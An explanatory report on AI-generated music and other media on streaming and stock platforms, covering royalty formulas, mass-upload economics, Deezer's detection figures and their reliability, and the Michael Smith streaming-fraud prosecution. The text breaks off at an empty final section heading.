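# AI-Generated Music, Stock Images and Short Videos on Online Platforms: How Much There Is and Who Is Paid for It

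## How platforms pay uploaders, and what cheap generation changes

Generative AI models can produce a finished song, picture or short video from a written prompt. Many people upload the results to platforms that also carry human work: music streaming services such as Spotify and Deezer, stock libraries such as Adobe Stock that license pictures to publishers and advertisers, and video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. These platforms mostly pay by use. Musicians earn from streams, photographers from licences, and video makers largely from advertising.

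For most of these platforms' history, the labour of making a song or photograph limited how much one person could upload. Generators have removed most of that labour, but the basic payment formulas predate them and mostly don't depend on how an uploader made a work. Spotify says that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it."

### What the generators make, and what they cost

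Suno, an American company, sells a generator that turns one prompt into a complete song with vocals and instruments. Each request yields two versions, and the company learns from which one the user prefers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Costbench's *All Suno Plans & Pricing*, checked on 5 November 2026, lists the Pro plan at $10 a month and the Premier plan at $30. Suno says the monthly credits are enough for up to 500 songs on Pro and 2,000 on Premier. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance therefore pays 2 cents a song on Pro and 1.5 cents on Premier.

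That price applies only to someone who keeps every song generated. Costbench also collects reports from users who needed 20 to 100 attempts to get one song they liked, and from one who spent about $40 of credits on a single track.

Until September 2026, Suno's paying subscribers could download as many songs as they made. The company's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) then set a limit of 20 downloads a month on Pro and 60 on Premier, to make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music." Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* points out that subscribers may not release or sell a song until they have used a download on it. The cost of a releasable song therefore rose to 50 cents on either plan. However, Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's editing suite, so their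 cost per song may be roughly what it was before.

Udio, a rival, charges $10 and $30 a month for its two paid plans, according to Costbench's *All Udio Plans & Pricing*. It no longer lets users download songs, a change that its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, announced in *A New Era of Music* as part of a deal with Universal Music Group, the largest record company. The makers of image generators such as Midjourney and video generators such as Google's Veo also commonly sell a monthly allowance. The video generators produce clips a few seconds long, which uploaders can join into longer videos.

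### A pool, a commission and a share of advertising

Spotify does not pay a fixed price per stream. Each month, in each country, it sets aside a royalty pool from subscriptions and music advertising and divides it by what it calls streamshare. The general name is pro rata payment:

**payment = pool × (track's streams ÷ all streams)**

Spotify pays rights holders according to their share of streams. Its *How is streamshare calculated?* (2023) gives the example of an artist whose music accounts for one in every 1,000 streams in Mexico. The rights holder receives one dollar of every $1,000 in the Mexican pool. According to the same source, a share of one in every million streams worldwide brought in $10,000 on average in 2024, ten times the figure for 2014. MusicRadar reported that Spotify paid out more than $11 billion in 2025.

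Spotify first pays a record label or a distributor. Distributors, such as DistroKid and TuneCore, deliver musicians' tracks to streaming services for a fee or a cut. Spotify does not know exactly how much the uploader ends up with. Spotify's Charlie Hellman says in ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* that after the money reaches the label or distributor, "we sort of lose visibility."

Some economists favour user-centric payment, in which each subscriber's fee goes only to the artists that subscriber played. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $7 to the pool, and one plays artist A 900 times while the other plays artist B 100 times. Pro rata payment gives A $12.60 and B $1.40, while user-centric payment gives them $7 each. In *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023), Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero favour user-centric payment, partly because pro rata payment takes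 poor account of how many people listen to an artist. The choice matters for generated music because a playlist of background sound that runs all night earns far more under pro rata payment.

Stock libraries pay contributors a percentage of each licence sold rather than a share of a pool. Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* lists 33% for pictures and 35% for video, so a photo licensed under a plan of ten a month for $29.99 earns its contributor $0.99. Shutterstock, a rival library that bars contributors from submitting generated images, pays them between 15% and 40%, depending on how many downloads they have had since January. Its large subscription packs bring the price of a download as low as 20 to 30 cents, and *Why am I still seeing $0.10 earnings at higher levels?* explains that the company then pays a minimum of ten cents. Contributors at the 15% and 40% levels therefore both earn ten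 cents on a 25-cent download.

For ordinary videos, YouTube pays the uploader 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on the video. Uploaders usually quote their revenue per thousand views (RPM) after the platform's cut. If the advertisements on a video bring in $4 for every thousand views, its RPM is $2.20. Payment for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, works more like payment for music, because YouTube pools the advertising money and divides it among uploaders according to views.

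### Extra streams and diverted streams

Generated tracks can cost other musicians money in two ways, each affecting different people. If a service has a monthly pool of $4,000 and a million streams, each stream is worth 0.4 cents. A pianist and a singer with 10,000 streams each would earn $40 apiece.

Suppose generated tracks get 250,000 extra streams, perhaps because people leave rain sounds on overnight, while listening to everything else stays the same. The pool is still $4,000, but it is now divided among 1.25 million streams, so the rate falls to 0.32 cents per stream. Payments to the pianist, the singer and everyone else with 10,000 streams fall to $32 each, and the uploaders of the generated tracks receive $800 in total.

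Suppose instead that listeners play the same 250,000 generated streams in place of other music. The total stays at a million streams and the rate at 0.4 cents. If the generated music is mostly quiet piano, the pianist might fall to 4,000 streams and $16 while the singer still earns $40. The uploaders receive $1,000, all of it from the artists whom listeners played less. Artists can therefore lose income even when the rate per stream is stable.

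Spotify warns that mass uploading and similar tactics can "dilute the royalty pool." Tracks dilute the pool only when they are streamed, no matter how many are uploaded, although unplayed tracks still cost money to store and clutter search results.

Stock licences and ordinary video advertising mostly avoid the first kind of loss, because one contributor's sale does not lower the percentage another receives. Uploaders can still lose income through diversion. A photographer who loses Shutterstock sales to generated pictures on other sites also moves up Shutterstock's payment levels more slowly, and so receives a smaller percentage of the remaining sales.

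Some extra streams come from streaming fraud, which means playing tracks with bots or hired accounts to collect royalties. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) gives a condition for when this is profitable. Suppose a subscription costs $10, of which $7 goes into the royalty pool, and a fake account costs the fraudster $12, including the fee for the service that runs it. For an artist with almost no real listeners, fraud is then profitable if a fake account can play more than about 1.7 (12 ÷ 7) times as many streams as an average subscriber without detection. Under user-centric payment, each $12 account would return at most $7, so the fraudster would always lose money.

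Yu nonetheless defends pro rata payment, arguing that fraud is self-limiting. Each fake stream lowers the value of all streams, including the fraudster's, until buying more is no longer worthwhile. But the limit can be very high. With the prices above, and fake accounts that stream ten times the average without being caught, Yu's upper bound is nearly twelve fake streams for every real one.

### When mass uploading pays

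An uploader who cares only about money will go on adding items for as long as

**expected income per item > cost of making it + cost of uploading it**

Expected income here is the average over all uploads, including those that earn nothing. Someone who spends $500 recording a song needs 125,000 streams at 0.4 cents each to recover it, and will think carefully before recording another. If a song costs two cents to generate, five streams at the same rate cover the expense.

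An uploader could make a profit even if most of their songs earned nothing. Suppose an uploader made 1,000 songs before Suno's download limit, using two months of the Pro plan for $20 in total, and pays a distributor a flat $25 a year for any number of tracks. (The distributor's price and the stream counts are invented.) Over the year, 950 of the songs earn nothing, 49 reach 500 streams each and earn $98 between them, and one gets onto a popular playlist, reaches 50,000 streams and earns $200. The uploader earns $298 and spends $45, for a profit of $253. On average, each song earns about 30 cents and costs 4.5 cents.

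Adobe Stock accepts generated images and pays contributors at least 33 cents for each licence sold through its large subscriptions. If an image costs two cents to make and nothing to upload, one sale at that rate covers the cost of 16 images.

Platforms, distributors and generator companies can change the sum in several ways:

| Rule | Income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $298 | $45 | $253 profit |
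| Distributor charges $1 per track | $298 | $1,045 | $747 loss |
| Generator charges 50 cents per downloaded song | $298 | $525 | $227 loss |
| Limit of 20 uploads a month | $72 | $35 | $37 profit |
| No payment below 1,000 streams | $200 | $45 | $155 profit |

A fee per track is the most effective of these, because it grows with the number of tracks. In this example, a fee above about 25 cents would eliminate the profit. A musician with ten songs would pay $10 under the one-dollar fee and recover it after 2,500 streams. Suno's download limit works the same way, at least for users who cannot get around it through Suno Studio or another generator.

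An upload limit reduces an account's total profit without changing the profit per track. At $37 a year, one account is hardly worth anyone's time, but the uploader can open more, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the platform checks who is behind each account.

The minimum-stream threshold removes the $98 earned by the middling tracks but doesn't affect the hit, so the uploader's income depends on a single song. If each song has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a hit, about 37% of batches this size will contain none and lose money. Spotify has applied a threshold of 1,000 streams in twelve months since 2024, and CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023) notes that the withheld money stays in the pool for other rights holders.

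In Value the Markets' *Spotify paid $9 billion in royalties in 2023*, Hellman defended that threshold by arguing that a growing number of uploaders had sums like $0.03 or $0.36 that they could not withdraw, because DistroKid had a minimum withdrawal of $5.35. That holds for a person with one little-played song, but someone with a thousand such songs in one account can withdraw the combined total, and so had more to lose from the change.

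A threshold may even increase fraud from bought streams. Yu finds that a low threshold changes nothing, because cheaters would have passed it anyway, but a slightly higher one leads them to buy just enough extra streams to qualify. This raises total fraud and leaves every artist in the model worse off. However, Yu treats each track as a separate artist. A threshold would force a fraudster who spreads a fixed number of fake streams thinly over thousands of tracks to concentrate them on fewer, where they are presumably easier to notice.

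### Uploads, catalogue and listening

The share of music on a service that is generated can be measured in at least three ways. The *upload share* is the fraction of items newly delivered in a given period that are generated. The *catalogue share* is the fraction of all items stored on the platform that are generated. The *consumption share* is the fraction of streams, downloads or views that go to generated items.

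Generated music's shares of uploads, the catalogue and consumption can differ widely. For example, a service that stores 100 million human-made tracks could begin to receive 100,000 new ones a day, 40,000 of them generated. The upload share would be 40%, but after a year the catalogue share would be only about 11%, because the old tracks are still there. If listeners played a generated track once in every 200 streams, the consumption share would be 0.5%, and under pro rata payment generated tracks would receive that same share of the money. The upload share makes headlines, like the 44% that Deezer announced in April 2026, which *Dream machine* (2026) cites, but the consumption share matters much more for musicians' income.

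A platform can work out all three if it can tell which items are generated. A distributor knows only about the items it handles. A generator company knows how many songs its users make and download, but not where the files end up or whether anyone plays them. Outsiders are in the worst position. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) argues that their main obstacle is getting a representative sample of a platform's content, because personal recommendations determine what each user sees. Most published figures therefore come from companies with a stake in the subject.

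Even a platform has to estimate how much of its material is AI-generated. It may use a detector, software that classifies a file as generated or not based on its signal, or look for a watermark, a hidden signal that the generator embeds in its output. Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better suited to this kind of counting than to verdicts on single files, because the platform can adjust a total for errors that would be unfair to an individual uploader. But counting watermarks misses material from companies that don't add them.

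Correcting for detector errors matters most when the true share is small. Suppose a detector catches 95% of generated tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones. On the imaginary service, the measured upload share would be 38.6%, close to the true 40%. If the error rates were the same for the tracks people play, the measured consumption share would be about 1.5%, three times the true share, because most of the flagged streams would be of human-made tracks.

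Any count also depends on how the counter separates fully AI-generated items from AI-assisted ones. A *fully AI-generated* item comes entirely from a generator working from a prompt, with no human performance, photograph or footage in it. An *AI-assisted* item is the work of a person who used AI for part of the job, such as mixing a recording or retouching a photograph. Spotify describes the use of AI in music as "a spectrum, not a binary," and some items are hard to classify. For example, Suno lets paying subscribers record their own voice and build a song around it. Susser and colleagues report that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its labelling policy after users complained that real photographs retouched with AI tools carried the same label as wholly generated ones.

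### The word "slop"

*AI slop* is a common, loosely defined term for low-effort generated content that people publish in bulk. *Dream machine* lists press headlines from January 2026 reporting that the head of Universal Music Group had attacked the growth of "AI slop" on streaming services and that YouTube's chief executive had made managing it a priority for the year.

Some people call nearly anything AI-generated "slop", but Spotify uses the word for a set of tactics: mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to rank higher in search, and artificially short tracks. People can do all of these without AI, though AI has made them easier. Under Spotify's usage, a human recording uploaded forty times under different titles would count as slop, but a carefully made AI-generated song would not.

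The narrower usage seems more useful for setting rules, because a platform can find duplicates and bulk uploads in its own records but cannot observe how much effort went into a song. If one song took dozens of attempts and $40 of credits, and another from the same generator cost two cents and was uploaded without anyone listening to it, a detector would mark both as generated.

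## Deezer: counting generated music in uploads and in listening

Deezer, a French music streaming service much smaller than Spotify, has run a detector on newly delivered tracks since January 2025 and announces the results every few months. No other platform has published such a long series of measurements. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks and does not usually tag AI-assisted ones.

### Uploads since January 2025

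The first row of this table comes from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer*, and the other rows come from Deezer's own releases. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Announced | Generated tracks a day | Upload share | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | 90,000 |
| 16 April 2025 | over 20,000 | over 18% | 91,000 |
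| 11 September 2025 | over 30,000 | over 28% | 77,000 |
| 12 November 2025 | about 50,000 | about 34% | 97,000 |
| 29 January 2026 | about 60,000 | about 39% | 94,000 |
| 20 April 2026 | almost 75,000 | about 44% | 95,000 |
| 21 July 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at the June peak | about 90,000 |
| 13 October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

Deliveries of generated tracks grew ninefold in about a year and a half. Deliveries of everything else hardly changed, apart from a dip in September 2025 that may be partly due to rounding. Musicians therefore do not seem to be delivering less music than before, though the last column also includes any generated tracks that the detector missed.

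Some press reports misdate these figures. We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) dates the 30,000 tracks and 28% to June 2025, but Deezer announced them that September in *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). According to the notes below the headline of Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the share passed 50% "on peak days", so the average for June may have been a little under half.

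Deezer's running total is higher than its daily figures imply. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer's press officer, Wendel (2026), reports that the company detected more than 42 million generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. If the daily number changed at a steady rate between announcements, the total would be only about 29 million. Deezer doesn't explain the difference. Some of the other 13 million may have been in the catalogue before 2025. Others may have been uploaded later but gone undetected until Deezer updated its software to recognise another generator, in which case the daily figures were too low when Deezer announced them.

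### How the detector works

A typical music generator has one part that composes the music as a compressed sequence of codes and another, the decoder, that turns those codes into a sound wave. Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, tried to recognise the decoder while ignoring the music itself.

A detector trained on human recordings that are mostly classical and generated ones that are mostly pop can score well just by recognising classical music. To avoid this, the researchers took 25,000 human-made tracks and passed each through nine versions of the software that generators use to compress and rebuild sound. Each copy kept the notes, performance and file quality of its original and differed only in the traces that the decoder left. A small neural network could then tell copies from originals with 99.8% accuracy,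 using snippets less than a second long. It also detected 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, Meta's music generator, although its training data contained no songs made from prompts.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by the same three researchers and Kamil Akesbi, explains where such traces come from. A decoder starts with relatively few values per second of music and increases their number in stages to the tens of thousands that an audio file needs. The layers that do this repeat the same operation at fixed intervals, which adds faint tones at evenly spaced frequencies. For example, a layer that turns 2,000 values per second into 16,000 adds a tone every 2,000 hertz. The frequencies of these tones depend on the network's design, not on the music it learned from, so a generator leaves the same pattern in a piano ballad as in a rap track.

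Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, summarise the method that follows from this:

1. Average the track's frequencies over its whole length, so that the changing notes blur together and the constant tones stand out.
2. Subtract the smooth background, leaving only the peaks.
3. Compare the peaks between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz with the patterns of known generators.

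This simple procedure was more than 99% accurate in the Deezer researchers' tests. Deezer can also tell which generator made a track, because each has its own pattern.

### How far to trust it

Deezer says the detector it uses misses about two in every 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in every 10,000 human-made ones. With about 90,000 human-made tracks arriving each day, that would mean fewer than nine wrong flags a day. If these rates are right, detector errors barely affect Deezer's figure for the share of uploads that are generated.

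Altered audio is much harder to classify. Playing a song 10% faster moves a peak from 8,000 to 8,800 hertz, where the detector does not look for it. When Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch of their test tracks by up to two semitones, the detector missed nearly all the tracks from two popular families of decoders. Heavy file compression also caused many misses. A detector trained on one family of decoders usually failed on the others. Further training restored accuracy in each case, but Afchar and colleagues point out that there will always be another alteration or generator, and they compare the upkeep to that of antivirus software.

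Dugelay and colleagues at the École Centrale de Lyon, working with two of the Deezer researchers, have since built a detector that handles changes of speed. It slides the expected pattern up and down the frequency scale until it fits. The detector remained highly accurate on songs played at 0.7 to 1.4 times their normal speed and could work out how much they had been sped up. It was less accurate on pitch-shifted songs and still needs retraining for each new generator.

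*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) independently compared 11 detectors, including Deezer's published frequency method, on music from ten generators. Deezer's method reached 97.6% accuracy on ordinary files, with human-made and generated music weighted equally. Its results were unstable on generators left out of the training data, and it missed 94% of generated tracks after changes to pitch or tempo.

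Most of these failures lead to undercounting. When alterations hid the traces in the first Deezer study, the detector labeled the track human-made, and its accuracy on genuine recordings stayed above 99%. That would make Deezer's upload share a low estimate. However, Liu and colleagues also tested the frequency method on 8,672 human-made tracks from before 2010, and it wrongly flagged 5.6% of them, or about one in 18. This was the best result in the comparison, but it is far above one in 10,000. At a rate of 5.6%, Deezer would wrongly flag about 5,000 tracks a day.

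Liu and colleagues trained the method on their own data and gave it ten-second excerpts, so they did not measure the system that Deezer runs. Deezer reports a much lower false positive rate but does not describe the test that produced it.

### From uploads to listening

Generated tracks make up a far smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer (2025) put their consumption share at about 0.5% in November and said that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer (2026) raised both figures in January, to as much as 3% of streams, of which up to 85% had been fraudulent in 2025 "depending on the month." Since then the company has given the consumption share as 1–3%. Taking out the fraud leaves

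**genuine share = 1–3% × (1 − 0.85) = 0.15–0.45% of all streams**

This calculation applies the fraud rate from the worst month of 2025 to the whole range. In a month when 70% of the streams were fraudulent, the genuine share would be 0.3–0.9%. The true share would be lower if Deezer missed some fraud and higher if it missed some generated tracks. The total also still includes fraudulent streams of other music. Deezer says fraud made up 8% of all streams in 2025, and excluding it raises the range slightly, to 0.16–0.49%.

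By the same figures, fraudulent streams of generated tracks make up 0.85% to 2.55% of all streams. That is roughly a tenth to a third of the fraud on Deezer, so most fraudulent streams are of tracks that the detector has not flagged.

Deezer concludes that people upload generated tracks mainly to commit fraud. The share of fraudulent streams is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because Deezer keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces genuine listening but does not stop bots. Suppose a track has 100 genuine and 100 fraudulent streams, and leaving it out of recommendations cuts the genuine ones to 20. The fraudulent share rises from 50% to 83% with no increase in fraud. Michigan Public (2025) reports, citing Deezer's Manuel Moussallam, that the company found its 70% figure for fraudulent streams after taking generated songs out of playlists to see how many people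 would still play them. According to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), most generated tracks are never streamed, and their uploaders may have hoped for real listeners but found none.

Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it detects from the royalty pool but still pays for genuine streams of generated tracks. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) that the pool is 70% of subscriber revenue. That would put €700 of every €1,000 subscribers pay into the pool, and generated tracks would receive about €1 to €3.40 of it if Deezer divided the pool by share of streams. Deezer's formula gives more weight to the music it thinks fans value most, so the actual amount may differ.

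Deezer claims that up to 85% of all streams of generated music were fraudulent. The Star also misreports this figure, saying that Deezer removed up to 85% of fraudulent streams of generated music.

### Apple Music's figures and Deezer's business in detection

Apple Music reports a similar gap. Fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of its monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). The head of Apple Music, Oliver Schusser, gave both numbers on a Billboard podcast in August 2026, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐*).

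Generated music's share of listening on Apple Music is below Deezer's 1–3% but close to Deezer's range without fraud. It is unclear whether Apple also removes fraudulent streams before calculating its share, and the two services' figures agree only if it does. Apple's lower share of uploads could reflect a different mix of distributors or a detector that catches less. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, writes that the platforms are betting that the low level of listening may not last.

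Apple's figures are useful partly because Deezer has a commercial interest in its own figures. Since January 2026, Deezer has licensed its detector to other companies, and fast growth in generated uploads and a high rate of fraud help to sell it. Sacem, which collects royalties for French songwriters, is a customer, and Billboard uses the detector to check the songs in its charts.

Deezer's announcements tend to use the most striking number available. The headline figure of half of all uploads comes from peak days, and the 85% figure comes from the worst month for fraud. By April 2026, Deezer was stating in the body of its release that 85% of the streams were fraudulent, without "up to", while an old note further down still gave 70%. Its releases also quote a forecast of musicians' lost income from CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies, and Deezer contributed to the study behind that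 forecast.

Deezer has a different reason to report a low consumption share, since it credits its own restrictions with keeping listening down. But its researchers published their methods and their methods' weaknesses, and Apple, which measures separately, finds the same wide gap between uploads and listening. The upload trend and the low level of genuine listening therefore seem fairly secure. The fraud rate and the detector's false positive rate depend much more on Deezer's own statements.

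Afchar and colleagues called their first paper a caveat to "a flourishing market of artificial content checkers" and criticised companies whose detectors outsiders could not examine. Deezer describes the detector it now sells as proprietary.

### Generated tracks in new members' playlists

In November 2026 Deezer announced that more than 53,000 people had joined the service in October, and that 57% of them already had at least one generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). The 57% figure seems to contradict the findings above.

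A tiny share of listening can easily produce such a figure, because one track is enough to count. Suppose that 0.3% of the songs people save are generated, the middle of the range for genuine listening, and that a new member brings 281 songs. Then

**chance of at least one generated song = 1 − 0.997²⁸¹ ≈ 57%**

On average, such a person would have less than one generated song among the 281, and may rarely play it. In reality, generated songs are probably concentrated in some people's playlists, so reaching 57% would take larger collections or a somewhat higher share of generated songs.

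Small detector errors also matter more here than in the upload figures. If Deezer wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-made tracks, fewer than 3% of people with 281 songs would have at least one such error. At three in 1,000, errors alone would produce the whole 57%.

The new members may not be typical either. Dent (2026), in *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms*, reports that since June 2026 Deezer has offered a tool that finds generated tracks in playlists on rival services. People who found generated tracks that way had a reason to switch. Deezer contrasts the 57% with the 74% of streaming users in its latest survey who thought their playlists contained no generated music, but the two figures come from different groups of people.

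### What listeners can hear and what they say they want

The survey is the second that Deezer has commissioned from Ipsos, a polling company. For the first, in October 2025, Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. It used quotas to match each country's population. Before answering, everyone heard three tracks, two of them generated, and had to judge which were which. Deezer reported that 97% failed, and has since repeated that 97% of people can't tell the difference.

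If passing the test meant judging all three tracks correctly, someone guessing at random would pass one time in eight, or 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of the respondents passed, so they did worse than chance. They must have tended to choose the wrong answer on at least one track, perhaps because a generated song sounded convincingly human or the real one sounded artificial. The result shows that generated music can fool most people, but three tracks are too few to show how often it does.

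In the same survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 69% thought it should earn lower payouts than human-made music. Among streaming users, 40% said they would skip a generated track without listening, and 66% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. The share who were curious fell to 61% in the 2026 survey, which again covered 9,000 people in the same eight countries. Opinion changed most in the United States, where 37% thought AI was a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points from a year earlier.

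In 2026, 54% of respondents found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Even so, 80% wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well, which Deezer's detector does not usually tag.

Luminate, a company that tracks music sales and streams, also found interest declining. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that some of the people Luminate surveyed went from a positive view of AI music to a negative one between May and November 2025. About a third were indifferent.

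Experiments support the poll results, which alone may not reflect how people listen. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, who found that an AI label reduced listeners' engagement even when the music was human-made. The economists Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement found that people, mainly pop listeners, would pay less for generated music once they knew its origin. Many people apparently object to generated music that they would not recognise by ear. Deezer's labels may therefore reduce listening to it, separately from the platform's other restrictions.

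### Deezer's restrictions on generated tracks

When Deezer launched the detector, it announced that it would exclude generated tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and from the playlists its editors compile. Deezer (2025) confirmed in April that it had begun removing them from recommendations. Exclusion mainly reduces an uploader's chance of a hit. In the earlier example of someone with 1,000 generated songs, losing the one playlist hit would cut the year's profit from $253 to $53.

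Deezer has also labelled generated music for listeners since June 2025. It labels a whole album if its detector flags at least one track. The company says this reduces errors, but a human-made album with a single generated interlude gets the same label as a fully generated one. In April 2026 Deezer stopped storing high-resolution versions of generated tracks, which saves space without affecting royalties.

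In July 2026 Deezer said it would start deleting generated tracks that uploaders had used for fraud, along with any that nobody had streamed for six months. The unstreamed tracks earn nothing, so deleting them takes no income from mass uploaders, who can also replace them cheaply.

A musician whose work the detector flags by mistake has more to lose. Exclusion from recommendations makes it more likely that nobody will find the song, and Deezer could then delete it after six months without a stream. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, warn that false positives can do irreparable financial and reputational harm. They recommend using a detector's score as one signal for a human reviewer and not as the only basis for automatic enforcement, but Deezer automatically excludes flagged songs from recommendations.

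Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets users remove fully AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, from their search results. In the latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music. The switch will depend on the same detector, so a generated song may still appear if someone pitch-shifted it before uploading.

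## The Michael Smith fraud case and Universal's suit against DistroKid

Deezer has estimated that in some months up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. The emails of Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, show how someone can profit from fraudulent streams. From 2017 to 2024, Smith used thousands of automated accounts to play songs he owned, most of them AI-generated, on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, and collected the royalties.

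Federal prosecutors in Manhattan quote the emails at length in their indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). Smith later pleaded guilty to one of the three counts, so the details were never tested at trial.

### What 1,040 accounts could earn

On 20 October 2017, about a year before he began using generated songs, Smith emailed himself a breakdown of his daily streams and what they were worth:

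| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming accounts | 52 cloud-computing accounts × 20 | 1,040 |
| Plays a day | 1,040 × 636 | 661,440 |
| Royalties a day | 661,440 × $0.005 | $3,307.20 |
| Royalties a month | $3,307.20 × 30 | $99,216 |
| Royalties a year | $3,307.20 × 365 | $1,207,128 |

At 636 plays a day, an account starts a new song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. Each of Smith's accounts would have brought in about $95 a month, about eight times the $12 monthly cost of a fake account in Yu's model of streaming fraud.

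Smith's estimate of half a cent per play was too high. In February 2024 he boasted in another email of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per play. At that rate, an account would earn about $57 a month, still nearly five times Yu's cost.

Smith's scheme depended on pro rata payment. Under user-centric payment, his 1,040 accounts would have cost $12,480 a month at Yu's prices and earned him at most $7,280.

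The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Smith later had as many as 10,000 active accounts at times, and that between about 2020 and 2023 he set aside more than $1.3 million of his royalties to pay for accounts. In one month of 2023 the accounts produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Averaged per day, that is about four times the rate in his 2017 email. At 0.3 cents a play, the month's streams would be worth roughly $243,000.

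### Why he needed so many songs

If Smith had put all 661,440 daily plays on one song, it would have reached 241 million streams in a year, and the streaming services would have been suspicious because nobody had heard of it. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he complained to an associate in May 2019. Spread over 10,000 songs, the same plays come to about 66 a day for each song.

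To explain this, the prosecutors write that if a fraudster spread a billion fake streams across tens of thousands of songs, each song would be streamed only "a couple of times." Each would actually get at least 10,000 plays. Their point still holds, because 10,000 plays over several years is ordinary for a little-known musician.

Smith's own totals were probably of that order. The indictment gives the number of generated songs only as "hundreds of thousands." If there were 400,000, then 4 billion streams would average 10,000 plays and $30 per song. A song that cost $500 to record would have lost money, so spreading the plays this thinly made sense only if songs cost almost nothing to make.

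Smith's own catalogue was too small, so he used a music publicist's, and later offered other musicians fake streams for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither approach gave him enough material, and in 2018 he began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, whom the indictment does not name.

Under a contract from February 2019, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, and Smith would own them outright. He would pay $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The minimum fee works out to 20 cents to $2 a song. By June 2019 Smith reported earning about $110,000 a month, and 15% of that would be $16,500. He wrote, however, that the chief executive and the promoter were each receiving 10%, and under either arrangement the supplier's pay rose with the number of bot streams.

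In March 2019, the chief executive wrote to Smith, "This is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'." The files were named with strings of letters and digits, and Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles and artist names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" for a song and "Calorie Event" for an artist.

This was years before Suno launched. By the summer of 2026, five Suno Premier subscriptions costing $150 in total would have covered 10,000 songs with vocals in a month, and the subscriber would have owed Suno no share of the royalties.

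Spotify's requirement that a song have 1,000 streams in twelve months to earn royalties took effect as Smith's scheme was ending. If he had 400,000 songs and divided his plays evenly among them, over five years and four services, each would have received only about 500 plays a year on Spotify and earned nothing there under this rule. But he could have met the threshold by playing half as many songs twice as often. A thousand plays a year is fewer than three a day, so the threshold does little to make fraud spread across many songs easier to notice.

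### Whose money it was

Smith drew royalties from two pools because he owned both the recordings and the songs. Streaming services set aside one share of their revenue for performers and record companies, and another for songwriters. Part of the songwriters' money goes through the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit that the US Copyright Office designated to collect royalties for the digital reproduction of songs. Both pools are divided largely according to the number of streams.

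Streaming services owe roughly the same total in royalties whichever tracks people play, so the U.S. Department of Justice describes the loss as falling on the songwriters and artists whose music had real listeners.

Each musician lost very little. Prosecutors first put Smith's takings at more than $10 million and later at more than $8 million. Even if he had taken $8 million in one year from Spotify alone, it would have been less than 0.1% of the $11 billion Spotify paid out in 2025. A musician who earned $1,000 would have lost about 73 cents. The actual loss was spread over several years and services, and no musician could have spotted it in a royalty statement.

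The streaming services received money from the subscriptions Smith bought for his bots. If he spent the whole $1.3 million on subscriptions and 70% of it went into the royalty pools, other rights holders got back about $900,000 and the services kept about $400,000, before the cost of delivering billions of plays and looking for the fraud. The loss fell on the other rights holders rather than the services, though services have other reasons to stop fraud, including their relations with the record companies.

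### Five years of warnings

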